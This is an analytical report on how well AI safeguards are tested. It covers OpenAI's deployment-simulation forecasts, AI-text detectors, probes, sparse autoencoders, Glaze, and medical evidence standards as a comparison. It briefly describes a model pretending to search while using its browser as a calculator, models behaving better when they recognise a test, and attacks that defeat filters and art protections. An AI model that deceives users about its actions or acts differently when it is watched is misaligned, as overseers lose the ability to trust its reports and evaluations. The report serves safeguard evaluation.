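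OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and also applied the method to three earlier releases after the fact. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

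OpenAI already used a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with these older prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model. In the 13 cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction 12 times and the older prompts 7 times. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the older prompts 16.

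The simulation did less well when compared with the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate overall. It did better where rates changed a lot, but nobody knows in advance which rates will.

The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live system, which engineers may be able to fix. The team estimated that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

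The forecasts were also less independent of the release than "preregistered" suggests. The team registered its first set on March 6, before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and replaced them on April 20. The team didn't look at the outcomes until the next day, so it couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results. But the March forecasts did not beat the older prompts by a statistically significant margin (*p* = 0.13). The corrected version of the April forecasts did, narrowly (*p* = 0.047), although the team made those corrections after seeing the outcomes.

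The simulation also has the advantage of being harder to recognise as a test. Models can often recognise an ordinary safety test and may behave better during it. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Outside researchers can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can run a weaker version of the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. In the OpenAI paper, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are uncommon in those older chats.

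Simulation can't reliably detect rare failures. By the rule of three, a failure must occur in about 3 of every 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of appearing in a simulation of 100,000. If it occurred once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million would have about a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The sampled users also weren't responding to the new model's safeguards, so the method can't replace an adaptive test.

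New abilities can cause failures that old conversations would not reveal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. It also added monitoring of whole tasks before letting employees use the model again.

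## Safeguards whose supporting findings did not hold

Findings behind safeguards fail for three main reasons, and each calls for a different response from the deployer. Some are wrong from the start or reported misleadingly, and a misleading claim needs a correction. Others hold only in narrower conditions than those where people rely on them, so they need wider testing. And some protections work until people learn to defeat them, after which they need repeated repairs or a replacement.

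Several of the best-documented failures never reached a product, so they cost researchers time but left no users unprotected.

### Misleading claims

In 2022 Redwood Research tried to build an extremely reliable filter through adversarial training. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to reject any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Injuries were an arbitrary stand-in for catastrophes. Contractors wrote passages that fooled the classifier, and the team trained the classifier on those passages. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reported that filtering cut the share of continuations with injuries from about 2.4% to 0.003%.

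The low failure rate was correct, but it was not due to adversarial training, because the classifier had reached 0.003% before that training began. A cautious threshold, which rejected a third of all continuations, helped keep the rate low. After the training, the rate was 0.002%. The test set had about 100,000 continuations, so 0.003% means roughly two failures among the 67,000 that the classifier accepted. With two observed failures, the 95% interval for the true average is about 0.2 to 7.2, so the test could not show whether adversarial training had helped on ordinary stories. The training did help somewhat against deliberate attacks, as contractors then took twice as long to find failures.

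Redwood Research corrected its own account in September 2022, four months after the paper. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of the original announcement "too positive". After publication, a team member had written a continuation in about 40 minutes in which a character dies gruesomely, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. The team also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks.

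Nobody deployed this filter. The same 40 minutes of work before publication would have revealed its weakness, a small effort for a project that had collected thousands of attacks. Careful readers could have noticed part of the problem without any test, because the abstract reports the 0.003% for the classifier without adversarial training.

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had shown it to be 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Workado had also said that it used blog posts and Wikipedia entries to develop the detector. According to the complaint, as summarised in Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025), it had trained the model only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT.

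Inside Global Tech also describes the test a little differently from the FTC, as covering non-academic text written by AI. If the test contained no human writing, the 53% means the detector missed nearly half of the AI text, and it doesn't measure how often the detector mislabeled human writing as AI. Either way, Workado could have found the problem by trying its detector on a few hundred blog posts.

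The FTC approved a final order against Workado on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detector works without reliable evidence, and it required the company to email customers about the settlement. Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing, CyberScoop reported.

### Detectors of AI-written text

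OpenAI was far more open about its own detector's limits. Its announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (January 31, 2023), reported a detection rate of 26% and a false positive rate of 9%. OpenAI advised against basing decisions mainly on the tool and against using it for short texts or languages other than English. It withdrew the tool on July 20, after 170 days, because of its "low rate of accuracy".

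OpenAI's published error rates already showed that nobody should use its classifier to accuse a student of cheating. If ChatGPT wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the classifier would flag 26 of those and 81 of the 900 written by students, so about three in four flags would be wrong. OpenAI had measured the rates on deliberately difficult texts, and the classifier might have done better on ordinary essays, but teachers had no way to know whether it would.

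None of the three reasons applies to OpenAI's case, because the finding held. The company had run the test, which takes little effort, published the result and released the tool anyway, partly to learn whether an imperfect detector would be useful.

An overall false positive rate can also hide much higher rates for some groups. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven widely used detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61.22% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.19% of the American ones. Even the lower rate would mean one or two false accusations in a class of 30, though the team described the detectors' accuracy on the American essays as near-perfect.

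Checking the essays with a second detector would not have helped much. All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, their average false-positive rate of 61.22% would imply about three such essays at most (0.6122⁷ × 91).

The detectors probably shared mistakes because many of them relied on similar signals. One is perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

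exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to write predictable text, so a low value suggests that a model wrote it. But people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which also makes their text easier to predict.

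To test this explanation, Liang's team had ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays sound more like native speakers' writing. The false positive rate fell to 11.77%, even though an AI had edited every essay. The team also had ChatGPT simplify the American essays, and the share flagged rose to 56.65%. The second result is weaker evidence because flagging text rewritten by ChatGPT isn't clearly a mistake.

The study's samples were also small, and most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, a model from 2019. The writers differed in age and assigned task as well as native language, so language may not explain the whole gap. The 61% is therefore a poor estimate for current detectors. But the test needed only 179 essays, which other people had already collected, so any company selling a detector to schools could have run it.

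The detectors also missed text written by ChatGPT. Liang and colleagues found that a simple attempt at evasion cut the detection rate for ChatGPT's admissions essays from up to 100% to no more than 13%. Students trying to cheat could therefore be less likely to be flagged than some honest students. The team advised against using the detectors in schools. OpenAI withdrew its own detector three months after the study appeared, but did not mention the study in its notice.

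### Probes that learn surface patterns

Some activation probes also respond to the style of a text when they should respond to its meaning. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on open models from three families to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probes classified more than 98% of them correctly, much as earlier papers had reported. But on two datasets not used in training, they detected between none and 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and at most 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

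To find out what the probes had learned, the team then tested a simple program that counted words and short phrases. It was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar data, so the usual test could not distinguish a probe that recognized harmful meaning from a program that only counted words. This does not prove that the probes also relied on particular words.

A more direct test used harmless versions of the harmful prompts. A language model replaced the dangerous parts and kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labelled between 63% and 92% of these prompts as harmful. When the language model also changed the phrasing, the probes correctly labelled 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Single alarming words also caused false positives, at a rate of between 40% and 80% on a set of harmless questions such as how to "kill" a computer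 process.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2025. They trained a probe on about 4,000 prompts, and it scored 0.999 out of 1 on new datasets with new jailbreaks.

Differences in the training data probably explain part of this. Smith's team noticed that its harmless prompts included questions, while its harmful prompts from HarmBench were all instructions, so a probe could have done well just by detecting question marks. The team removed such clues and added harmless prompts that looked harmful. Wang's data may have had the reverse flaw. One of its harmful training sets was ForbiddenQuestions, and a probe trained on it to associate questions with harm could easily miss the instructions in HarmBench.

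The two teams also measured different things. Smith's 0.999 is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Wang's team counted correct decisions at a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and on new data every harmful prompt scores 0.4 and every harmless one 0.1. The ranking is perfect, so Smith's measure would be 1, but the probe would miss every harmful prompt. A company that deploys a probe needs both a good ranking and a threshold that still works on its own traffic.

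Wang and colleagues tested probes like those in research papers, not a deployed product. Google's production team had tested its own probes on unfamiliar kinds of input, so these results are not evidence that the probes in Gemini fail in the same way. They do show that a score of 98% on familiar data is weak evidence that a probe will work on unfamiliar data. Researchers could have found the problem in the earlier papers with almost no effort, using a second public dataset and a word-counting program.

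### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

Smith's team had included ordinary probes mainly as a standard of comparison for sparse autoencoders, a more ambitious method of reading concepts inside a model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations *x* from a large dictionary of directions *d*:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant, and almost all of the strengths *f* are zero for any one token. Researchers hoped that each direction would represent one concept people could understand, such as danger or violence. A detector using only a few relevant concepts should then not rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and should work better than an ordinary probe on new kinds of prompt.

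Many researchers had worked for years in the hope that this was true, but it had not been established, and the test results were evidence against it. A detector that used a single direction could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 directions did well on familiar prompts, but on new ones it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

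The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because they had helped the team discover the question-mark problem. Without that discovery, the ordinary probe would presumably have learned to rely on the same clue. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that simpler methods can also find such flaws, and that adding sparse autoencoders to other detection methods brought no consistent improvement.

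The two studies agree, but they are not fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's team described its new results as "substantially more negative" than those in its earlier post on the subject. Smith and colleagues, however, mention work at Anthropic that found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology. They also cite signs that the method can help when many training labels are wrong, so its advantage as a detector may be real but limited to narrow conditions.

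Google DeepMind's team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority but kept using them to explore data and investigate odd behaviour. By December 2025 the team had moved towards methods it could test on concrete tasks (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The detector was an experiment and never protected any users. Researchers could have run the deciding test much earlier, since training an ordinary probe on the same prompts is one of the easiest experiments in the field.

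### Glaze and other protections for artists

Glaze, a free program from the University of Chicago, is meant to let artists post pictures online without others using them to train an image generator to copy their style. It makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it. If Φ(*x*) stands for the features that an image model extracts from a picture *x*, Glaze looks for a change *δ*, small enough that people hardly notice it, for which

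Φ(*x* + *δ*) ≈ Φ(*x*′)

where *x*′ is a picture in a different style. A generator trained on the altered pictures should then learn the wrong style.

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reported that the protection succeeded more than 92% of the time in normal conditions and more than 85% of the time against attempts to remove it, based mainly on ratings by artists. The team posted the paper in February 2023 and released the program in March. By June, people had downloaded it more than 740,000 times. The team told users that Glaze was not a permanent solution and that future attacks might defeat it.

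Outsiders began testing Glaze early. Spawning, a company with its own service for keeping art out of AI training, wrote in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it seemed to have bypassed the protection. Shan and colleagues knew of several attempts in the first three months and judged that none had succeeded.

In June 2024, 15 months after Glaze's release, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reported a more thorough test of Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. People recruited online compared imitations based on protected pictures with imitations based on unprotected ones. All three tools failed, because the best attacks produced imitations about as good as those made from unprotected pictures.

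Most of the artists the team approached did not want to take part in the study, so the judges were mainly members of the public. Artists might have been stricter. But the public includes many of the people who buy art, and several artists in Shan's own survey doubted that the public would notice differences that artists could see.

Hönig and colleagues concluded that even a forger with little skill could have defeated Glaze from the start, before people had time to adapt to it. They used only techniques that already existed when Glaze came out. In early experiments, Glaze became much weaker without any deliberate attack, when they trained the image generator with a common, freely available program instead of the slightly different one that Shan's team had used.

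So part of the original result held only in narrow conditions, and testing with a second training program would have been an easy way to discover this before release. Shan's team had tested its own safeguard against several kinds of countermeasure but still missed attacks that outsiders found.

Hönig's team told the makers of all three tools about its results before publishing them. The Glaze team confirmed that the strongest attack greatly weakened the protection in version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. It said the attack also often reduced the quality of the imitation, especially for faces and textured art. It then released version 2.1, which is more resistant, and continued to offer the program.

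The two teams still disagree about whether artists should use such tools. The Glaze team compares its program to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. But an updated virus scanner protects the whole computer from then on, whereas an updated Glaze does nothing for pictures a forger has already downloaded. Hönig and colleagues argue that any tool of this kind has the same problem, because the artist must choose the protection first and the forger can choose an attack years later.

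Whether an artist gains from imperfect protection depends on what they would do without it. Artists who have to show their work online to find customers lose little by using Glaze. But in Shan's survey, about half of the artists who posted online expected to remove some of their work or post less because of AI imitation. An artist who instead keeps posting as before because of Glaze could end up worse off than without it.

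The Glaze website describes two published attacks, including the one from Hönig's team. In June 2025 the University of Cambridge announced another, by researchers there and at two other universities. They found that neither Glaze nor NightShade, a related tool, could reliably stop AI models from training on artists' work. People had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times. The researchers identified images protected by NightShade with 99.98% accuracy, then removed the protection. The announcement gives no accuracy figure for Glaze, so it is weaker evidence about that tool.

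### Cheap tests and the missing failure rate

The training method that Anthropic's AI agents devised, a case from 2026, belongs with these seven. It did well on small models but gave no clear improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 does not belong with them, because the research behind the model's classifiers concerned universal jailbreaks and Anthropic called this one narrow.

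| Case | Main reason for failure | In public use? | Would a cheap test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text classifier | None, the published figures were poor | Yes | OpenAI ran one and published it |
| Seven text detectors (Liang and colleagues) | Narrow conditions | Yes | Yes, 179 existing essays |
| Workado's text detector | Misleading claim, according to the FTC | Yes | Yes, ordinary web text |
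| Glaze and similar tools | Narrow conditions, then adaptation | Yes | Partly, a second training program |
| Redwood's injury filter | Misleading report | No | Yes, 40 minutes of attacks |
| Probes for harmful prompts (Wang and colleagues) | Narrow conditions | No | Yes, a second dataset |
| Sparse autoencoders as detectors | Narrow conditions | No | Yes, an ordinary probe |
| Anthropic's automated training method | Narrow conditions | No, a test only | Probably not |

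Four of the eight cases concern products that the public could use. In most of the eight, somebody could have found at least part of the problem before release using existing data or software. That is encouraging, but it partly reflects how such cases are discovered. Outsiders usually have small budgets, so they tend to find failures that a cheap test can reveal. Failures that only an expensive test would reveal may be just as common but remain unknown.

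Nobody knows how many safeguards are in use, so no failure rate can be calculated from the four failed products. Four failures would be 8% of 50 safeguards but 0.08% of 5,000. All eight cases were included because something went wrong, so the share that involved products, four out of eight, cannot be generalized either.

Public tools are also easier to test. Anyone could run an essay through a text detector or download Glaze, but a filter inside a company's chatbot may fail without outsiders noticing. Text detectors and art-protection tools are therefore probably overrepresented among these cases, and neither is much like the classifiers and probes that AI companies use to safeguard their models.

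The count also depends on how cases are defined. The table groups seven text detectors, each a separate product, in one row. The 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025 could add up to 12 more cases of protections that failed once attackers adapted, though many papers proposing such defences never lead to a product.

It is just as hard to decide what counts as a failure. According to *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, influential papers that are plainly wrong are rare, and most claims are true in some sense but incomplete. The cases here fit that description fairly well. For example, Redwood's 0.003% figure was correct, and Glaze worked with the training program its makers used. Counting only false results would leave almost no failures in this list, while counting every safeguard that did worse in use than in its paper might make nearly all of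 them failures.

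## Evidence standards in medicine

Medical researchers have counted how often accepted treatments turn out not to work, a count nobody can yet make for AI safeguards. The count is possible in medicine because treatments leave public records on their way to patients, and other researchers sometimes retest them years after doctors adopted them.

### From first trial to everyday treatment

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials in people. In phase I, researchers look for a safe dose in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. In phase II, they look for signs that the drug works in patients, and in phase III they compare it with a placebo or the usual treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Most phase III trials are randomised, meaning that researchers assign patients to the drug or the comparison by chance. Otherwise doctors might give the drug mainly to patients who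 were likely to recover anyway.

Before the first patient joins, researchers should register the trial in a public database and state which outcome they will measure. Otherwise, a team could measure ten outcomes and report only the best one. If the drug did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the team would still have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. Yet only 76% of the 109 trials examined in *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024) were registered in advance, and another 23% were registered after they had started.

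A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether a company may sell the drug. Its reviewers examine the trial data rather than relying on the published paper. Guideline panels advise doctors on when to use the drug. Many panels use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and drops if, for example, the trials were small or their results disagree. Doctors can therefore see when a recommendation rests on weak evidence.

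Surveillance continues after approval because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected harms, and the regulator can add a warning or withdraw the drug.

### The 17-year delay

People often say that medical research takes 17 years on average to reach practice. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found three sources for the figure, each based on a different measure. One estimated the time from original research to use in practice. Another traced papers on newborn care back through four generations of citations, which spanned 13 to 21 years. In the third, 17 years was the upper limit for the time from discovering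 a drug to selling it.

The first of these estimates is the sum of average delays from separate studies of different stages. One of those studies had found a delay of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculate that allowing for this range would change the total to between 17 and 23 years. They also suggest that several estimates agree because citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, which makes longer delays hard to measure.

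The average also covers very different histories. Even for the same disease, doctors can be too slow to adopt one treatment and too quick to adopt another. Experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs as standard treatment for heart attacks until six years after a review had supported them. Meanwhile, doctors gave heart attack patients lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years without any evidence that it worked.

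Comparing 17 years with the 111 days that Constitutional Classifiers took to reach a product would therefore be misleading. A closer comparison is the time from a drug's first clinical tests to its approval, which was 8.2 years in one American study in the review and 7.5 years in another. More than three-quarters of that time passed before the company applied for approval, so most of the delay came from producing the evidence rather than from the regulator. Morris and colleagues point out that some delay is necessary for safety, and that researchers rarely study how much.

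### How often accepted practice is overturned

A medical reversal occurs when a new and usually better study finds that an established practice is no better than what doctors did before, or than doing less. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed articles published in the New England Journal of Medicine from 2001 to 2010. Of the 363 articles that tested an existing practice, 146 (40%) reversed it.

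The 40% rate cannot be applied to medicine as a whole. Researchers seldom spend money retesting a practice unless they have some reason to doubt it, and a leading journal is more likely to print a result that will change what doctors do. Both tendencies would make the rate higher in the sample than in medicine generally. But the sample also leaves out practices that nobody has tested properly, and those may be wrong more often.

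Two later studies of other journals found lower rates. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered general medicine, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covered cancer. Both counted only randomised trials.

| Study | Tests of existing practice | Reversals | Share of those tests | Share of all articles or trials on a practice |
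|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 363 | 146 | 40% | 11% of 1,344 articles |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% | 13% of 3,017 trials |
| Cancer journals | 495 | 64 | 13% | 4% of 1,542 trials |

The last column is lower because it includes studies of new treatments, which cannot reverse anything. Anyone who quotes a reversal rate therefore has to say what it is a share of. (HealthDay's *Reversal of Medical Practices Common Over Past Decade* gives the figure of 1,344 articles.)

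Some of the reversals also rest on inconclusive trials. One trial on Herrera-Perez's list compared 16 people taking the sleeping pill zopiclone with 12 taking a placebo, far too few to rule out a useful effect. Another, on yearly mammograms from about age 40, found 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% fewer to 4% more. Systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question, confirmed 53% of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 28%. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found no review for the rest.

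The evidence for other reversals is much stronger. Guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial with about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more problems than they prevented.

A high reversal rate is partly a good sign, because a field that never retested anything would have a rate of zero. Three medical journals published 1,644 randomised trials of existing practice in 15 years or less.

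### Three pandemic treatments

In March 2020 a journal published a French study of 36 COVID-19 patients that drew attention to the antimalarial drug hydroxychloroquine as a possible cure (Fortune, 2024). After six days, the 20 patients who took the drug had less virus than the others, but the researchers had not assigned patients to treatment at random. On March 28 the FDA authorised the drug for emergency use in hospital patients who could not join a trial.

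For an emergency authorisation, the law requires only that it be "reasonable to believe" that a product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA relied on the French study, laboratory results, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified comparison group, and other countries' guidelines (FDA, 2020).

The agency revoked the authorisation on June 15, after 79 days. By then a randomised trial with 150 patients had found that the drug did not clear the virus any faster, and a much larger trial had found no survival benefit. FDA scientists had also reconsidered the laboratory results and concluded that the authorised doses were probably too low to act against the virus, while higher doses would be toxic.

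The French study had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Retraction Watch (2020) reported that a later review in the same journal found that the results did "not justify any conclusion at all". The journal did not retract the paper until December 2024, more than four years after the regulator had corrected its decision.

Elgazzar and colleagues reported in a preprint that ivermectin, a drug against parasites, cut Covid-19 deaths by more than 90% in a randomised trial in Egypt. The preprint server withdrew the paper on July 14, 2021, because of plagiarism and anomalies in the data, after a medical student, Jack Lawrence, and others raised concerns.

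By then the result had spread into peer-reviewed work. One published meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of several trials, had relied partly on the Egyptian data, and its authors had to retract it, according to Retraction Watch (2021). A blog post from NEJM (2022) describes the corrected version, in which the survival benefit became meaningless without the fraudulent and possibly flawed studies. Another review team submitted its paper in August 2021 without knowing of the withdrawal, as Cruciani admits in *Correction*. However, the team had used GRADE and rated the evidence as low or very low in certainty, so readers still had a useful warning even though the team had missed the fraud.

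Doctors' prescriptions of ivermectin for COVID-19 did not follow the evidence. Breindel (2026), in *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics*, cites an official American alert from August 2021, by which time weekly ivermectin prescriptions had risen from about 3,600 before the pandemic to more than 88,000. Large randomised trials later found no meaningful benefit against the disease.

Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had the least published evidence behind it of the three when doctors adopted it. RECOVERY, a randomised trial in British hospitals, compared 2,104 patients who received the drug with 4,321 who received usual care. The results below come from the University of Oxford's statement *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020). A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with the drug.

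| Patients | Deaths within 28 days under usual care | Death rate with the drug, relative to usual care (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 41% | 0.65 (0.48–0.88) |
| Receiving oxygen only | 25% | 0.80 (0.67–0.96) |
| Neither | 13% | 1.22 (0.86–1.75) |

Britain's health secretary said dexamethasone would become part of standard treatment for coronavirus patients that same afternoon, June 16, 2020, according to Medical Xpress' *UK coronavirus patients to get dexamethasone steroid immediately* (2020). The researchers had not yet released a full paper, even as a preprint. In its announcement, which the politician Nigel Huddleston copied on his website, the government acknowledged that the data had not been peer-reviewed.

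In these cases the design of the study mattered more than peer review. A reviewer of the French paper can point out that the patients were not randomly assigned, but cannot make the two groups comparable afterwards. Randomising thousands of patients makes the groups comparable from the start. We can't tell from three famous cases how often this happens, and the Egyptian preprint shows that a paper can describe a good design without the data to back it up. In response, Lawrence and colleagues proposed that meta-analyses should include only trials whose individual patient data the analysts can check, according to a press release on Scimex.

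*Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, a continually updated review, judged even RECOVERY's dexamethasone trial to be at high risk of bias and rated the certainty of its results as low. Doctors and patients knew who was getting the drug, which can influence care, though this matters less when the outcome is death than when it is how patients feel. The government still had good reason to act, because the drug was cheap, familiar and already in stock.

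The choice of outcome also mattered, because comparing hydroxychloroquine and steroids by their apparent effect on the virus would have favoured the wrong drug. The FDA had thought that a fall in the amount of virus might predict a benefit to patients. Hydroxychloroquine seemed to produce such a fall but did not help patients. Early non-randomised studies had suggested that steroids might slow the clearing of the virus, but a steroid later saved lives.

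RECOVERY was quick mainly because its organisers had designed one trial to test several drugs. They began recruiting on March 19 and had enough dexamethasone patients by June 8. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports that the trial produced its negative result on hydroxychloroquine eleven days before its positive result on dexamethasone. The organisers continued the trial after hospitals had adopted dexamethasone, and found that higher doses of steroids harmed patients who were short of oxygen but did not need a machine to help them breathe.

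### Preprints and their published versions

Several teams have compared medical preprints with the journal articles that followed. Davidson and colleagues found that peer review did not change the conclusions of any of their 109 trials, and that 81 reported the same results in every version. By the rule of three, zero changes in 109 trials is compatible with a true rate of change of up to about 3%. A similar study, *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, found differences of some kind in 55% of 119 trials but a changed main conclusion in only two.

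The results are slightly less uniform for other kinds of research. *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints vs Peer-reviewed Journal Articles* (Janda, Khetpal and colleagues, 2022) compared 547 preprints, most of them observational studies, with their journal versions. The interpretation stayed the same in 96.2% of pairs, and the main numerical results were identical in 81.1%. One author cofounded medRxiv, the preprint server studied, as the paper discloses. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the preprint and journal versions of 184 abstracts from the first months of the pandemic. A main conclusion changed distinctly in 17.2% of the abstracts on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others, but only one abstract contradicted its earlier version.

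All four studies leave out preprints that were never published in a journal. There could be many of these, since *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* found that only 22% of COVID-19 preprints had appeared in a journal within a year. In Janda's sample, 77% had appeared within two years, so the share left unpublished depends heavily on the server and the time allowed. Peer review may be most useful for keeping bad papers out of journals, an effect that can't be detected by comparing preprints with their published versions.

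Two versions can also agree and both be wrong. If a journal prints a flawed preprint unchanged, the studies count the pair as agreeing. They show that peer review seldom changes the message of accepted medical papers, which could mean that the papers were sound or that reviewers missed the same mistakes as the authors. The rate of agreement may not be the same for papers on AI safeguards, because most of the trials in Davidson's sample had publicly registered their main outcome beforehand.

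### Approval on provisional evidence

The FDA can also grant accelerated approval, which sits between emergency authorisation and full approval, to drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can obtain it by showing that its drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if that trial fails or never takes place.

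Accelerated approval gets promising drugs to patients with few alternatives years earlier, but some of those patients take a drug that doesn't work. How many do so depends on how soon the confirmatory trial produces results and how firmly the regulator acts on them. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug remained approved until 2023, partly because its maker contested the withdrawal. A 2022 law lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

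Hydroxychloroquine lost its authorisation much faster, although the evidence for it was weaker to begin with. Large trials of the drug were already running when the FDA authorised it, and the agency could revoke the authorisation as soon as the conditions for granting it no longer held.

### What could carry over to AI safeguards

Accelerated approval suits AI safeguards better than the full medical process, because most of the evidence for safeguards, like the evidence behind an accelerated approval, is provisional. An attack success rate is a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the harm itself. A filter that stops more attacks in a test presumably prevents some harm, but the worst harms are too rare for any company to run a trial with them as the outcome.

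Advance registration would be the easiest of medicine's practices to copy. Before testing a filter, a team would publish the claim, the scoring method and the highest false positive rate it would accept. For an adaptive test, it can register how long the testers will have, what they will know and what will count as a success, but it can't list the attacks. A public register would also keep every version of a plan. OpenAI replaced its registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 with new ones after the model's release, which may have been reasonable, but readers need to be able to see such changes.

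A company could then release a safeguard based on a static test and commit to a confirmatory test by a fixed date, preferably an adaptive one run by outsiders. Some questions would take much less time to answer than in medicine. A company with millions of users could apply a new filter to a random half of conversations and the old filter to the rest, then compare false positives within days. Several companies or a government institute could also copy RECOVERY's design and test many safeguards at once against one comparison group.

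A withdrawal rule would specify in advance which result would end a safeguard's use and who decides. In medicine the regulator decides, which matters because a company has money and reputation invested in its product. The rule would also have to cover what happens after withdrawal, since removing a weak filter may leave users with no filter at all.

Other parts of the medical model suit AI safeguards poorly. A dexamethasone tablet is the same medicine today as in 2020, but a company may retrain a classifier every month, so a three-month confirmatory test would cover a version no longer in use. Small changes can matter, as RECOVERY found when it tested a higher dose. A workable compromise would be to register the test procedure, run a short form on every version and save the full adaptive test for major changes.

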